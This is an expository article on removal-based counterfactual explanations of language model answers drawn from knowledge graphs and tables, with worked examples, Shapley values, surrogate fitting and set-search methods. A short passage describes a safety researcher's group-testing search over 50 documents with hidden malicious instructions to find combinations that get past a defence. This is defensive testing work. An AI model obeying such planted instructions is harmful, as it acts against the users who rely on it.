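# Counterfactual explanations of language model outputs by removing parts of graphs and tables

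## Structured inputs and the removal test

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text in response to the text it receives. People often give these models structured material, such as the rows of a spreadsheet or a set of facts from a database, and may want to know which facts an answer depended on. One way to find out is to remove a fact, run the model again on the rest and see whether the answer changes. This procedure can be called a removal test, and researchers discuss it under the headings of perturbation, ablation and counterfactual explanation.

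A removal test uses a structured input, which is information given to the model as separate, labelled parts. A part is whatever unit the tester removes, from one table cell to a chain of linked facts.

### Graphs, tables and the text a model receives

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities, such as people, places or diseases, joined by labelled relations. The entities are the graph's nodes and the relations are its edges. *A Survey on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) writes the graph as $\mathcal{G} = \{\mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{F}\}$, where the three sets contain its entities, relations and facts. Each fact is a triple $(h, r, t)$ of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. Researchers have never agreed on a formal definition. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) collects several, some of which also require the graph to cover various topics or sort its entities into classes, for example. The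 simple definition is enough for removal tests, because they only require nodes and edges that can be removed.

Here is a small invented graph of three triples:

- (Ada Renn, born in, Lyon)
- (Lyon, located in, France)
- (Ada Renn, country of birth, France)

The model is asked which country Ada Renn was born in. The third triple gives the answer directly, and the other two give it when combined.

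A table holds its facts in rows and columns instead. This one, also invented, lists three suppliers:

| Supplier | Price | Delivery days |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | 40 | 7 |
| Birk | 35 | 14 |
| Corin | 45 | 9 |

The question is which supplier is cheapest among those that deliver within 10 days. Birk has the lowest price but takes 14 days, so the answer is Arden.

Most language models take a sequence of text as input, so a graph or table must first be converted into one, a step called serialisation. In their survey *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs*, Wu, Ritter and Xu (2025) list HTML, Markdown, LaTeX and JSON among the common target formats for tables, and warn that the conversion often loses structural information. In CSV, which separates cells with commas, Arden's row becomes "Arden,40,7", and only the 7's position links it to the heading "Delivery days".

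For graphs, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)* (2025) calls the same step verbalising and distinguishes fixed templates from conversion by a language model. The choice matters for a removal test. If a template turns each triple into its own sentence, removing a triple removes only that sentence. A second model writing the text may reword the remaining facts once a triple is gone, so the two inputs would differ by more than the removed triple.

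Format also affects how well models answer. *LTEM* (2026) compares serialisations of the same tables and reports exact-match accuracy, averaged over five models and three runs, of 0.812 with HTML, 0.808 with CSV and 0.777 with LaTeX. Those gaps are small, but Wu and colleagues cite tests in which leaving out the marks between sections of the input, or changing its order, lowered performance by up to 20%. A tester therefore has to hold the format and order fixed between runs, because otherwise a change in the answer could come from the layout.

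The graph or table may come from the user or from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection for material relevant to the question and gives it to the language model to answer from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) describes RAG as combining the memory held in a model's parameters after training with an external memory that the model can consult. Early systems fetched passages of text. GraphRAG systems, which *XGRAG* (Li, Bladinieres and colleagues, 2026) sets out to explain, fetch part of a knowledge graph, so the model receives related entities together with the relations between them.

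Some systems pass the graph to the language model through a neural encoder, a network that turns it into numerical vectors, instead of serialising it. This leaves no text to edit, but one can still remove nodes. Kor Sade, Arun and Puri (2026) study such systems in *Ex-GraphRAG*. They found that some nodes that contributed little to the encoder's output connected the more influential ones, and that removing them lowered performance by up to 28% on questions that need several linked facts.

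### The test in four steps

The procedure itself is short.

1. Give the model the full input and the question, and record the output.
2. Remove one or more parts and leave everything else as it was.
3. Run the model again on the reduced input, with the same question.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Li and colleagues write $g$ for the answering system, $G$ for the graph and $p$ for the part to be removed. The baseline answer is $a_0 = g(G)$, and the answer without the part is $a_p = g(G \setminus \{p\})$. They measure the part's importance as $1 - \mathrm{sim}(a_0, a_p)$, so a part scores higher the less the new answer resembles the baseline. For one-word answers like those in the two examples, it is enough to check whether the answer changed.

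Removing Arden's row from the supplier table leaves Corin as the only supplier within the limit. A model that handles the table correctly will then switch its answer from Arden to Corin, which shows that the original answer depended on Arden's row.

If the tester removes (Ada Renn, country of birth, France) from the graph, a competent model will probably still answer "France", because it can combine the other two triples. This shows only that the answer did not need the removed triple while the other two were present, and the triple may still have contributed to the answer in the first run. To learn more, the tester has to remove several parts together and look for the smallest sets whose removal changes the answer, or the smallest sets that preserve it when kept alone. If Ada Renn were famous, the model might give the right country with no triples at all, from its stored knowledge, meaning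 what it can answer from training alone.

In *KGRAG-Ex*, Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues (2025) built a medical knowledge graph by having a language model extract triples from reference articles. One exam question describes a baby whose missing kidneys led to too little amniotic fluid, which led to underdeveloped lungs, and asks whether doctors would classify this as an association, a dysplasia, a sequence or a syndrome. The system retrieved a path of two triples that linked the lung condition to the low fluid through a third condition, persistent pulmonary hypertension in the newborn. The model chose "an association" when given the full path, but changed its answer to "a sequence" when the middle node was removed.

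The medical name for this condition is the Potter sequence, so the second answer is correct. The model made its mistake when the node that the test identified as influential was present. The test measures how much a part influences the output, not whether it improves it, so this result is not a defect. It may be the most useful kind of result for someone looking for errors.

The third step, running the model again, is easy to underrate. In *Explaining Fine-Tuned LLMs via Counterfactuals*, Wang, Chen and Kabir (2025) look for small changes to a knowledge graph that produce a large change in meaning. But they measure this change by comparing weighted word frequencies in the text of the full and reduced graphs, without using the model's answers. Such a search can find the triples that matter most to the graph's wording, which may not be the ones that matter to the answer.

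### Where counterfactual explanations come from

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the logic of the removal test to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which attributes a difference in outcome between two cases to the one circumstance in which they differ. They show that 26 existing methods of explaining machine-learning models share this basis. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the results.

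*Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2014) introduced counterfactual explanations that identify a set of parts whose removal changes a decision. It considered programs that classified web pages by their words so that firms could keep their advertisements off objectionable pages. The vocabulary could range from tens of thousands to millions of words, and existing methods gave every word a score. Martens and Provost objected that a list of thousands of scores does not show a manager which combination of words led to the decision.

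They instead defined an explanation of a classifier $C$'s output on a document $D$ as a set $E$ of words from the document such that $C(D \setminus E) \neq C(D)$, while removing any proper subset of $E$ leaves the class unchanged. For one page classified as adult content, the set had six words. One of them was "welcome"; adult sites often open with a welcome notice asking visitors to confirm their age. The definition refers only to inputs and outputs, so it applies to any type of classifier.

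Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) approached a related idea from law in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted an explanation that a person refused a loan could use. In their example, the bank tells an applicant that it refused her because her income was £30,000, and that it would have lent to her if her income had been £45,000. Such a statement describes a "closest possible world", in which the smallest change to the facts yields a different outcome. This approach changes the values of facts to give the applicant a target, whereas Martens and Provost delete facts to identify what the existing decision was based on.

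Both proposals assumed a system that returns the same single score or decision each time it gets the same input. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) extend the idea to language models, which return whole texts that can vary from run to run. They asked GPT-2 a hundred times for "a horrible short story about a dog" and a hundred times for the same without "horrible". The average sentiment rose from negative to positive, but both batches contained positive and negative stories. When outputs vary like this, a claim that removing part of the input changed the answer has to be about many runs.

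Counterfactual explanations are one of several ways to explain an output. Another is to look at attention weights, the numbers inside the model that set how strongly it draws on each piece of its input at each layer. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 models and found that attention did not always match contribution to the output. The general instructions at the start of the prompt drew a lot of attention but contributed little, while the table drew modest attention and contributed a great deal. Attention was still partly informative. On 200 lookup questions, the cells with the most attention in the middle layers matched the model's answer 53.0% of the time for a Llama model and 43.9% for a Qwen model. Attention can therefore suggest which cells mattered, and a removal test can check whether they did.

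Gradients measure how fast the output changes under very slight changes to the numbers that encode the input, which Covert and colleagues describe as infinitesimal perturbations. But a triple is either in the input or not, and the effect of a very slight change may not reliably predict the effect of deletion. Computing a gradient also requires access to the model's internals, whereas a removal test does not.

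SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, also rely on removal, but they give each feature an importance weight instead of identifying a set of features whose removal changes the decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use three case studies to argue that such a set can explain a decision better than a list of weights. One can also prompt the model to explain its answer, but the explanation is another output and is not guaranteed to match the process that produced the answer.

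### Why structure helps

Removal works on ordinary prose too, but the tester must first decide what the pieces are. Goethals and colleagues used single words in two of their case studies and whole sentences in the third, and suggest that in industrial systems the pieces could be data from databases or spreadsheets. In prose, deleting a word or phrase may not remove exactly one fact. The table gives Arden's delivery time in one cell under one heading, but suppose the supplier data came as a sentence instead: "Arden charges 40 and delivers in a week, twice as fast as Birk, which needs 14 days." Deleting "in a week" does not remove Arden's delivery time, because a reader can still work it out from Birk's. Deleting "twice" leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning.

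Graphs and tables are already divided into parts with labelled meanings. When removing a part changes the model's answer, the tester can name the fact involved, which is harder to do for a single preposition removed from a sentence.

Li and colleagues report that their graph-based method beat a word-based one, RAG-Ex, by 14.81% in explanation quality across three question-answering datasets. This is weaker evidence for using structure than it looks, because they counted an explanation as correct if the graph part resembled the answer in meaning, and a part can resemble the answer without having influenced it. The better argument for structured inputs is the practical one that their parts have clear boundaries.

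Even that argument depends on how well the input is divided into parts. Li and colleagues used graphs that a language model had extracted from stories, and "Dr. Watson" and "Watson" could appear in them as separate nodes. Removing one node would leave much of the information about him under the other, so they merged such duplicates before testing.

### Inputs and outputs, not the computation between them

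A removal test examines how inputs affect outputs. Wachter and colleagues wrote that counterfactual explanations in general describe how a decision depends on external facts, without conveying the algorithm's internal state or logic. They saw this as an advantage because a person can act on such an explanation without understanding the system.

It is also a limit, as the supplier table shows. One program could discard every supplier slower than 10 days and then pick the lowest price. Another could sort the suppliers by price and go down the list until it reaches one that is fast enough. The two programs give the same answer whichever rows are removed, so removing rows cannot tell them apart.

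Real models differ internally in similar ways. Wang, Qin and colleagues blocked attention to the table in one quarter of a model's layers at a time. TAMA, a Llama-family model tuned for tables, lost 58.8 points of performance when they blocked the first quarter and only 6.5 when they blocked the last. Qwen models lost heavily whichever quarter was blocked. Deleting a row from the input, by contrast, removes it from every layer at once, so the test can show that an answer depended on the row but not where in the model, or by what steps, the row had its effect.

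## Which sets of parts explain an output

A removal test requires choosing which parts to remove, and a graph of 20 triples has over a million subsets. Researchers look for sets of parts whose removal changes the output, sets that preserve the output when kept alone, or scores that divide the credit among all the parts. These approaches can explain the same model's output on the same input quite differently, even when the graph has only three triples.

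### Counterfactual sets and sufficient sets

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parts of the input, and let $f(S)$ be the model's output when it receives only the parts in $S$. Everything else, including the question and the format, stays fixed, so the original output is $f(N)$.

- A counterfactual set is a set $C \subseteq N$ for which $f(N \setminus C) \neq f(N)$. Removing it changes the output.
- A sufficient set is a set $S \subseteq N$ for which $f(S) = f(N)$. Keeping it alone preserves the output.

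Both definitions assume that repeated runs give the same output, which the prompt-counterfactual explanations of Goethals and colleagues do not.

The whole input is always a sufficient set, and removing all of it will often change the answer, so finding a set of either kind explains little by itself. A useful set is either minimal, meaning that no smaller set within it also works, or smallest, meaning that no set with fewer parts works at all.

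Suppose a sales table has twelve rows of monthly figures and one row with the annual total. A model asked for the total can read it from the total row or add up the months. The twelve monthly rows form a minimal sufficient set, because the sum fails if any month is missing. This set is not the smallest, because the total row is sufficient by itself. Every smallest set is minimal, but a minimal set can be much larger than the smallest. Martens and Provost required only that a set be minimal.

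### The Ada Renn graph worked through

The graph about Ada Renn had these triples:

1. (Ada Renn, born in, Lyon)
2. (Lyon, located in, France)
3. (Ada Renn, country of birth, France)

Suppose the model answers "France" exactly when it has triple 3 or both triple 1 and triple 2. The three triples have eight subsets to try.

| Triples kept | Triples removed | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | none | France |
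| 2, 3 | 1 | France |
| 1, 3 | 2 | France |
| 1, 2 | 3 | France |
| 3 | 1, 2 | France |
| 2 | 1, 3 | not France |
| 1 | 2, 3 | not France |
| none | 1, 2, 3 | not France |

The leave-one-out score of a part is the change in the output when the tester removes only that part. Here the score is 0 for every triple, so a tester who only tried single removals would conclude that the graph did not affect the answer, even though the model cannot give the answer without the graph. Single removals work when an answer depends on one part that nothing else can replace, as in the medical question from Balanos and colleagues.

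The counterfactual sets are {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, and the minimal ones are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. The minimal sufficient sets are {3} and {1, 2}, of which {3} is the smaller.

Both lists reflect the model's two routes to "France", one through triple 3 and one through triples 1 and 2. The answer changes only when the tester breaks both routes by removing triple 3 and either triple 1 or triple 2. Such redundancy is common in knowledge graphs, which may store a fact directly and also store other facts that imply it.

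This relation is an established theorem in logic-based work on explanation. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) describe it as a duality of minimal hitting sets. A hitting set shares at least one member with every set in a collection. Each minimal counterfactual set is a minimal hitting set of the minimal sufficient sets, and the reverse also holds. So a tester who has found all the sets of one kind can work out the other kind without running the model again.

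The theorem does not carry over directly to removal tests, because it requires a stronger notion of sufficiency, in which the set guarantees the output whatever else is present. Suppose a graph contains (Ada Renn, country of birth, France), a conflicting triple that gives Belgium, and another triple that marks the Belgian record as withdrawn. A model might answer "France" from the French triple alone, "Belgium" when it also sees the Belgian one, and "France" again when it sees all three. The French triple is then a sufficient set, but only the French triple and the withdrawal notice together guarantee the answer. The two notions coincide if adding parts never undoes an answer, as in the earlier Ada Renn graph, but retrieved material that contains contradictions may well not meet that condition.

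Ignatiev and his co-authors use the same logical function as the Ada Renn graph, "(1 and 2) or 3", as their running example, but they start from an input in which only the first condition holds. This corresponds to a graph containing only triple 1, that Ada Renn was born in Lyon, so the model does not answer "France". Adding either missing triple changes the answer to "France". Their paper proposes explanations that also state what must stay fixed to guarantee the change. Adding triple 3 produces "France" whatever happens to the rest of the graph, while adding triple 2 does so only if triple 1 stays.

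### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

A list of sets can get long, and many users would prefer one number per part. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members, is a common choice. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the model answers "France" from the parts in $S$ and 0 if it does not. The value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

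The bracket is the difference that part $i$ makes when it is added to the parts in $S$. If all the parts are added to an empty input one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the parts in $S$ come before part $i$. With three parts in total, the fraction is 1/3 if $S$ is empty, 1/6 if $S$ has one member and 1/3 if it has two.

Triple 1 makes a difference only when it joins triple 2 with triple 3 absent, so its value is 1/6. Triple 2 gets 1/6 by the same reasoning. Triple 3 makes a difference when it joins the empty set, triple 1 alone or triple 2 alone, which gives 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3. The three values add to 1, the difference between the full graph and no graph.

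The Shapley values are a clear improvement on the three zeros from leave-one-out scoring. Leave-one-out measures a part's effect only when all the other parts are present, and redundancy then hides that effect. The Shapley value also counts the part's effect when some of the others are missing. It correctly gives some credit to every triple and most of the credit to the direct one.

But they do not show how the triples work together. A different graph might contain (Ada Renn, born in, Lyon) and two triples that each place Lyon in France in different words. The model now needs the birthplace triple and at least one of the other two. The birthplace triple makes a difference when it is added to either of the others or to both, so it scores 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3, and each of the others scores 1/6. These are the same scores as in the original graph, where the triple that scored 2/3 was enough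 by itself and the model could also do without it. Someone deciding whether it is safe to delete a triple from the database would have to look at the sets to find out whether the model can do without it.

### Fitting a surrogate to random removals

Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset, which is unaffordable for most real inputs. A surrogate is a cheaper way to get scores. The tester removes many random subsets, records what the model does each time and fits a simple formula that imitates the results. The usual formula is linear:

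$$\hat{f}(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if part $i$ stays in the input and 0 if it does not. The coefficient $\beta_i$ then serves as the score of part $i$.

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation (KG-RAG) with KG-SMILE*, apply this to systems that answer from a knowledge graph. Their method, KG-SMILE, removes sets of triples from the graph and gets an answer from each reduced version. It converts the answers into vectors and compares them with the original answer using cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, and Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution must shift to become another. It then fits a linear regression that weights each reduced version based on similarity, and uses the coefficients to identify the most influential entities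 and relations.

Zehtabi Sabeti Moghaddam and colleagues report explanations that are stable and "human-aligned", based on measures including fidelity, stability and accuracy. Stability matters because a method that samples at random could give different scores each time. Agreement with people is harder to interpret, because a correct explanation would not match their judgment if the model relied on a triple they did not expect.

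The choice of weights can change the explanation. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) describes a related method for the words of a prompt, in which an altered prompt gets less weight the further it is from the original. An adjustable width controls how fast the weight falls. With a very narrow width on the Ada Renn graph, only the full graph and the three single removals would count. All four give "France", so the best linear fit would have coefficients of 0, and the surrogate would fail in the same way as the leave-one-out scores.

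ContextCite avoids this by sampling uniformly from all subsets and giving every sample the same weight. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, designed it to find which parts of a context led a model to a statement, as distinct from parts that merely support the statement. They mostly used sentences as the parts, but their definition allows any portion of the text, so a serialised triple or table row would qualify. The procedure is:

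1. Record the model's response to the full context.
2. Draw random subsets of the context and remove everything outside them.
3. For each subset, compute the probability that the model would give the original response, without generating a new one.
4. Convert each probability $p$ to $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear formula better.
5. Fit a linear model with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to exactly 0.

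LASSO is a reasonable choice here because few parts usually matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. They found few relevant sentences in both a summarisation and a question-answering dataset, even in long contexts. The method therefore needs few removals. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 random removals were enough to fit the surrogate, whereas removing each sentence on its own would have taken 98.

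Two sentences accounted for most of that response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. A linear formula describes such a case well. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) acknowledges that the linear assumption may seem strong, but cites earlier work in which linear surrogates often predicted the effects of removals faithfully.

The Ada Renn graph is a case where the assumption fails. An ordinary least-squares fit to all eight subsets, with "France" as 1 and any other answer as 0, gives

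$$\hat{f}(x) = 0.25\,x_1 + 0.25\,x_2 + 0.75\,x_3.$$

The ranking is the same as with Shapley values, but some of the predictions are poor. For triples 1 and 2 without triple 3, the formula gives 0.5, although the model answers "France" every time. It also gives 1.25 for the full graph. A sum cannot represent two facts that matter only in combination, and questions that require linked facts are a main reason for using a knowledge graph. A tester can detect the problem by checking the surrogate's predictions on removals it was not fitted to. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this with a rank correlation between predicted and actual effects.

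Uniform sampling also works poorly when many parts are redundant. If five table rows each contain the answer, a random half of the table lacks all five in only one of 32 samples on average. Each row's fitted coefficient would be about 1/16, while its Shapley value would be 1/5. With a few dozen samples, the surrogate could easily miss the rows altogether.

### Searching for the sets directly

*RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) presents RAGE, an early interactive tool that explains answers from retrieved documents by searching for sets of those documents. It uses a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. One search starts from the full context and looks for documents whose removal changes the answer. These form a counterfactual set. The other starts from an empty context and looks for documents whose addition changes the model's unaided answer to a target answer.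 If the target is the original answer, these documents form a sufficient set. This second search has nothing to find if the model already gives the target answer unaided.

In both directions, RAGE tries all sets of one document, then all sets of two, and so on, until the answer changes or it reaches a limit on the number of tests. Among sets of equal size, it starts with those whose documents have the highest total relevance. The user can take the relevance scores from the retrieval system or from the model's attention, and neither requires extra removals. A bad relevance ranking can waste model calls or exhaust the limit before RAGE finds a set, but any set it finds is still as small as possible because it tries smaller sets first.

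On the Ada Renn graph, removing any one of the three triples would leave the answer unchanged. If triple 3 had the highest relevance, the fourth test would remove it along with one of the others, and the answer would change. A search that starts with no triples and adds them back would first test triple 3 alone and get "France". It would then stop, so the user would never learn that triples 1 and 2 together also suffice.

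In one demonstration, the user asks how many times Novak Djokovic won a player-of-the-year award between 2010 and 2019, and each document names one year's winner. The model answers 5, and RAGE cites five documents. This example shows why it is useful to distinguish necessity from sufficiency. A model that counts correctly needs all five documents to reach 5, but it would presumably answer 4 if any one were removed, so each document would be a counterfactual set by itself. Citing only the smallest counterfactual set would omit four of the five supporting documents.

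RAGE also reorders documents without removing any. It tests possible orders from most to least similar to the original, as measured by Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, until the answer changes. In one example, the model was asked for the best tennis player among Djokovic, Federer and Nadal, and it chose Federer. The first document ranked Federer highest by match wins, and every combination of documents that led to "Federer" included that document. Moving it to second place changed the answer to Djokovic.

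That result is a concern for removal tests, because removing a document moves all the later ones up a place, and that alone could change the answer. Testing every order is impractical, since ten documents can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but RAGE can test a random sample instead. The tennis cases are demonstrations, not a measured evaluation, so they show that position can matter but not how often it does.

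### Rules that hold whatever else is present

A counterfactual set describes what happens to the output when that set is removed and all other parts stay. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) look for rules that hold for every combination of the other retrieved sources. The user first defines a condition on the output, such as "the answer is France" or "the answer recommends an unsafe treatment". A retention rule for a set of sources states that the output meets the condition whenever the input includes all of them, and an omission rule states that the output meets it whenever the input includes none of them.

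A retention rule is therefore the stronger kind of sufficiency, which guarantees the output. For the Ada Renn graph, the minimal retention rules for "France" are {3} and {1, 2}, and the minimal omission rules for "not France" are {1, 3} and {2, 3}. In the graph with the withdrawn Belgian record, there would be no rule for the French triple alone.

A single failure can rule out many retention rules, which can save the search from testing every subset of sources. The search starts with the rule that mentions all the sources and works down to rules that mention fewer. A rule about a set of sources holds only if the output meets the condition for that set and for every larger set that contains it. If the output for {1, 2, 3} fails the condition in an input of four sources, no rule about {1, 2}, {3} or any other subset of {1, 2, 3} can hold, so the search skips them. If the full input fails, the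 search ends after one call.

The searches skip only a few calls on the Ada Renn graph. The search for retention rules needs seven calls instead of eight, because the failure of {1} rules out the empty set. The search for omission rules needs five. It first omits all the triples, then omits them in pairs. When the answer is still "France" without triples 1 and 2, the search doesn't need to test omitting either one alone.

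Rorseth and colleagues measured the savings using GPT-5 mini on 50 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each question requires two sources. They added irrelevant sources until each question had ten, which makes 1,024 subsets. Finding all retention rules took about 500 calls, and finding all omission rules took about 250. They regard ten sources as the practical limit and estimate that searching that many takes a few minutes.

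In a simulation with a perfectly consistent model, the retention search needed less computation than the other search. With the real model it needed more, because the model often gave the right answer without having both required sources. More retention rules therefore held than the benchmark's design predicts, and the search could skip less. Three commercial models showed the same tendency in a further test with five sources. The search found nearly all the retention rules that the benchmark's labels imply, but also a good number of others, so recall was almost perfect and precision was noticeably lower.

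I don't think the low precision reflects a fault in the rules, because the search checked each rule against the model's actual answers.

For example, one question was whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first. The benchmark marks one source for each band as required, but some supposedly irrelevant sources mentioned Beastie Boys songs released before 1996, the year The Shins formed. Any of these could replace the required source on the Beastie Boys. In other cases the models guessed, probably from what they had learned in training.

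Larger inputs can be handled by testing sources in groups. In one case study, a safety researcher has 50 documents with hidden malicious instructions and wants to know which combinations get past a defence. The script divides the documents into two groups, finds which groups a rule involves, discards the rest and splits what remains. After at most 78 calls, it finds two documents that succeed together but not separately. Testing every subset of the 50 documents would have taken about $10^{15}$ calls. The shortcut works only when few documents matter, because otherwise there is little to discard.

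### What explanations cannot have together, and what they cost

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) lists nine desirable properties of explanation methods and proves that certain combinations of them are impossible, so no method can have all nine. The paper studies classifiers whose features take values from fixed lists, not language models, but parts that are either present or absent fit that description. In the paper, a "sufficient reason" is a set of new values that would be enough to change a decision, whereas a sufficient set preserves one.

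The Ada Renn graph shows why one combination of requirements is impossible: a method cannot always return a non-empty explanation, build it only from what the input contains, and give the same explanations for all inputs with the same output. A graph with only triple 3 and a graph with only triples 1 and 2 both yield "France", but they have nothing in common, so they cannot share an explanation. No single explanation of why the model answers "France" can therefore also explain each particular input.

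Another conflict arises among three requirements, which are that an explanation always exists, that it is built from the input, and that any change to the facts it names changes the decision. In Amgoud and Cooper's example, a classifier chooses an outing. It picks the cinema on a freezing day for a friend who likes reading. Hot weather would change the choice to the beach and a taste for skiing would change it to the mountains, but mild weather or a taste for climbing would leave it at the cinema. Changing both facts does not guarantee a different outing either, since the classifier also picks the cinema for a skier in mild weather. The conflict does not arise when a tester only removes parts, because each part then has only one alternative, absence. A counterfactual set then exists as long as some removal changes the output. The conflict can arise again if the tester replaces values instead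 of deleting them.

Amgoud and Cooper also examine how hard explanations are to compute when the classifier is a known logical formula with yes-or-no features. Checking that a given change alters the decision takes one evaluation. Confirming that no change of smaller size alters it is co-NP-complete, and finding a change that works is NP-hard in general. No known method solves every case of these problems quickly as the number of features grows. Minimal sets are easier to find than smallest ones, since at most $n$ calls to a program that solves logical formulas are enough to find a minimal set.

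Nobody can write out a large language model as a formula of manageable size, so a tester has to get information by calling the model. The number of calls in the last column includes the run on the full input.

| Parts | Single removals ($n$) | Singles and pairs | All subsets ($2^n$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,576 |
| 98 | 98 | 4,851 | about $3 \times 10^{29}$ |

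Without any assumption about the model, the last column is the number of tests needed to be certain. A model could change its answer only when one particular subset is removed, and a tester who skipped that subset would wrongly report that no counterfactual set exists.

The search needs far fewer calls if adding parts never undoes an answer. The tester can then go through the parts once, removing each in turn and putting it back if the answer changes. After $n$ calls, the remaining parts form a minimal sufficient set, though not necessarily a smallest one. Which set remains depends on the order in which the parts are tried. On the Ada Renn graph, trying the triples in the order 1, 2, 3 leaves triple 3, while starting with triple 3 leaves triples 1 and 2.

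## Removing nodes, edges and paths from a knowledge graph

So far, each part of the Ada Renn graph has been a whole triple. A tester could instead delete the node for Lyon with everything attached to it, or keep Lyon and delete only the words "located in". These removals test different things, and the choice between them can determine whether a test finds anything.

### What each removal deletes

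Let $V$ be a graph's nodes and $E$ its edges, each a triple $(u, l, w)$ with relation label $l$. Li and colleagues define the two basic removals like this:

- Removing a node $v$ leaves the nodes $V \setminus \{v\}$ and the edges $E \setminus \{(u,l,w) \in E : u = v \text{ or } w = v\}$, so every edge that touches the node goes with it.
- Removing an edge $e$ leaves all the nodes in $V$ and the edges $E \setminus \{e\}$.

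Removing a node tests whether the answer depends on any of the graph's facts about an entity, and removing an edge tests whether it depends on one particular fact. If the model's input is just a list of triples, removing an edge is the same as removing a triple, and an entity disappears from the input along with its last triple. If the system also gives the model a list of entities, the entity stays on that list even after its last triple is removed.

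A tester can also remove a path, meaning a chain of triples, to see whether the answer depends on it. Removing only a relation's label tests whether the model needs to know how two entities are related or only that they are related.

Removing any single triple from the Ada Renn graph left the answer at "France". Removing the node for Lyon takes out triples 1 and 2, but the model can still answer from triple 3. The answer changes when we remove the node for Ada Renn, which takes out triples 1 and 3, or the node for France, which takes out triples 2 and 3. Removing single nodes therefore finds the two minimal counterfactual sets that removing single triples missed. The explanations are a bit disappointing, though, because the removed nodes are the person the question was about and the answer itself.

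Removing a node also deletes every triple it appears in. If an entity appears in forty triples, removing it deletes forty facts, and a changed answer does not show which of them mattered. Among their statistically significant results, Li and colleagues mostly found strong correlations between a node's importance score and its centrality in the graph, especially when they measured centrality by number of edges. They count this in favour of their method, but the correlation could also arise because removing a well-connected node deletes more text.

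### Earlier tests on graph predictors

Researchers were already removing facts from graphs before language models began reading graphs as text. Some of this work was on link prediction, the task of guessing which facts are missing from a knowledge graph. Link prediction models learn a vector for every entity and relation and use these vectors to score how plausible a new fact is.

Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, looked for the one existing fact that most influenced a predicted fact $(s, r, o)$. They considered the triples $(s', r', o)$ that share its tail entity and measured the influence of each as

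$$\Delta_{(s',r')}(s,r,o) = \psi(s,r,o) - \overline{\psi}(s,r,o),$$

where $\psi$ is the score from a model trained on the full graph and $\overline{\psi}$ is the score after retraining without $(s', r', o)$. In their illustration, the model predicts that Princess Henriette is a parent of Violante of Bavaria. The fact whose removal changes this prediction is that Ferdinand Maria is Violante's father.

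Retraining after every removal is slow, so Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimated the change in score with a first-order approximation. On two small graphs, their ranking of facts by estimated influence correlated at 0.94 and 0.99 with the ranking from retraining, averaged over ten predicted facts.

This procedure tests what a model learned from a fact during training. Deleting a triple from a language model's prompt doesn't change what the model learned in training, which may include the same fact.

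A closer ancestor of the removal test comes from Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*. They studied graph neural networks, which compute a representation of each node from those of its neighbours, on the task of sorting nodes into classes. The model stays fixed and only its input changes. An adjacency matrix $A_v$ records which nodes around node $v$ have edges between them, and the method learns a second matrix $P$ of zeros and ones to multiply it by, entry by entry:

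$$\bar{A}_v = P \odot A_v.$$

A zero in $P$ deletes an edge. The method adjusts $P$ by gradient descent, using a loss that rewards a changed prediction and penalises the number of deleted edges. It returns the smallest deletion it finds that changes the prediction.

Lucic and colleagues tested their method on three synthetic datasets in which a node's class depends on whether it belongs to a planted shape, such as a ring of six nodes. The method deleted between 1.5 and 2.4 edges on average, depending on the dataset. In at least 94% of the cases they could check, it deleted only edges inside the shape. It failed to change the prediction for between 7% and 39% of nodes, depending on the dataset. Random deletion changed the prediction for every node, but on the most densely connected dataset it removed about 503 edges on average, compared with 2.4 for their method.

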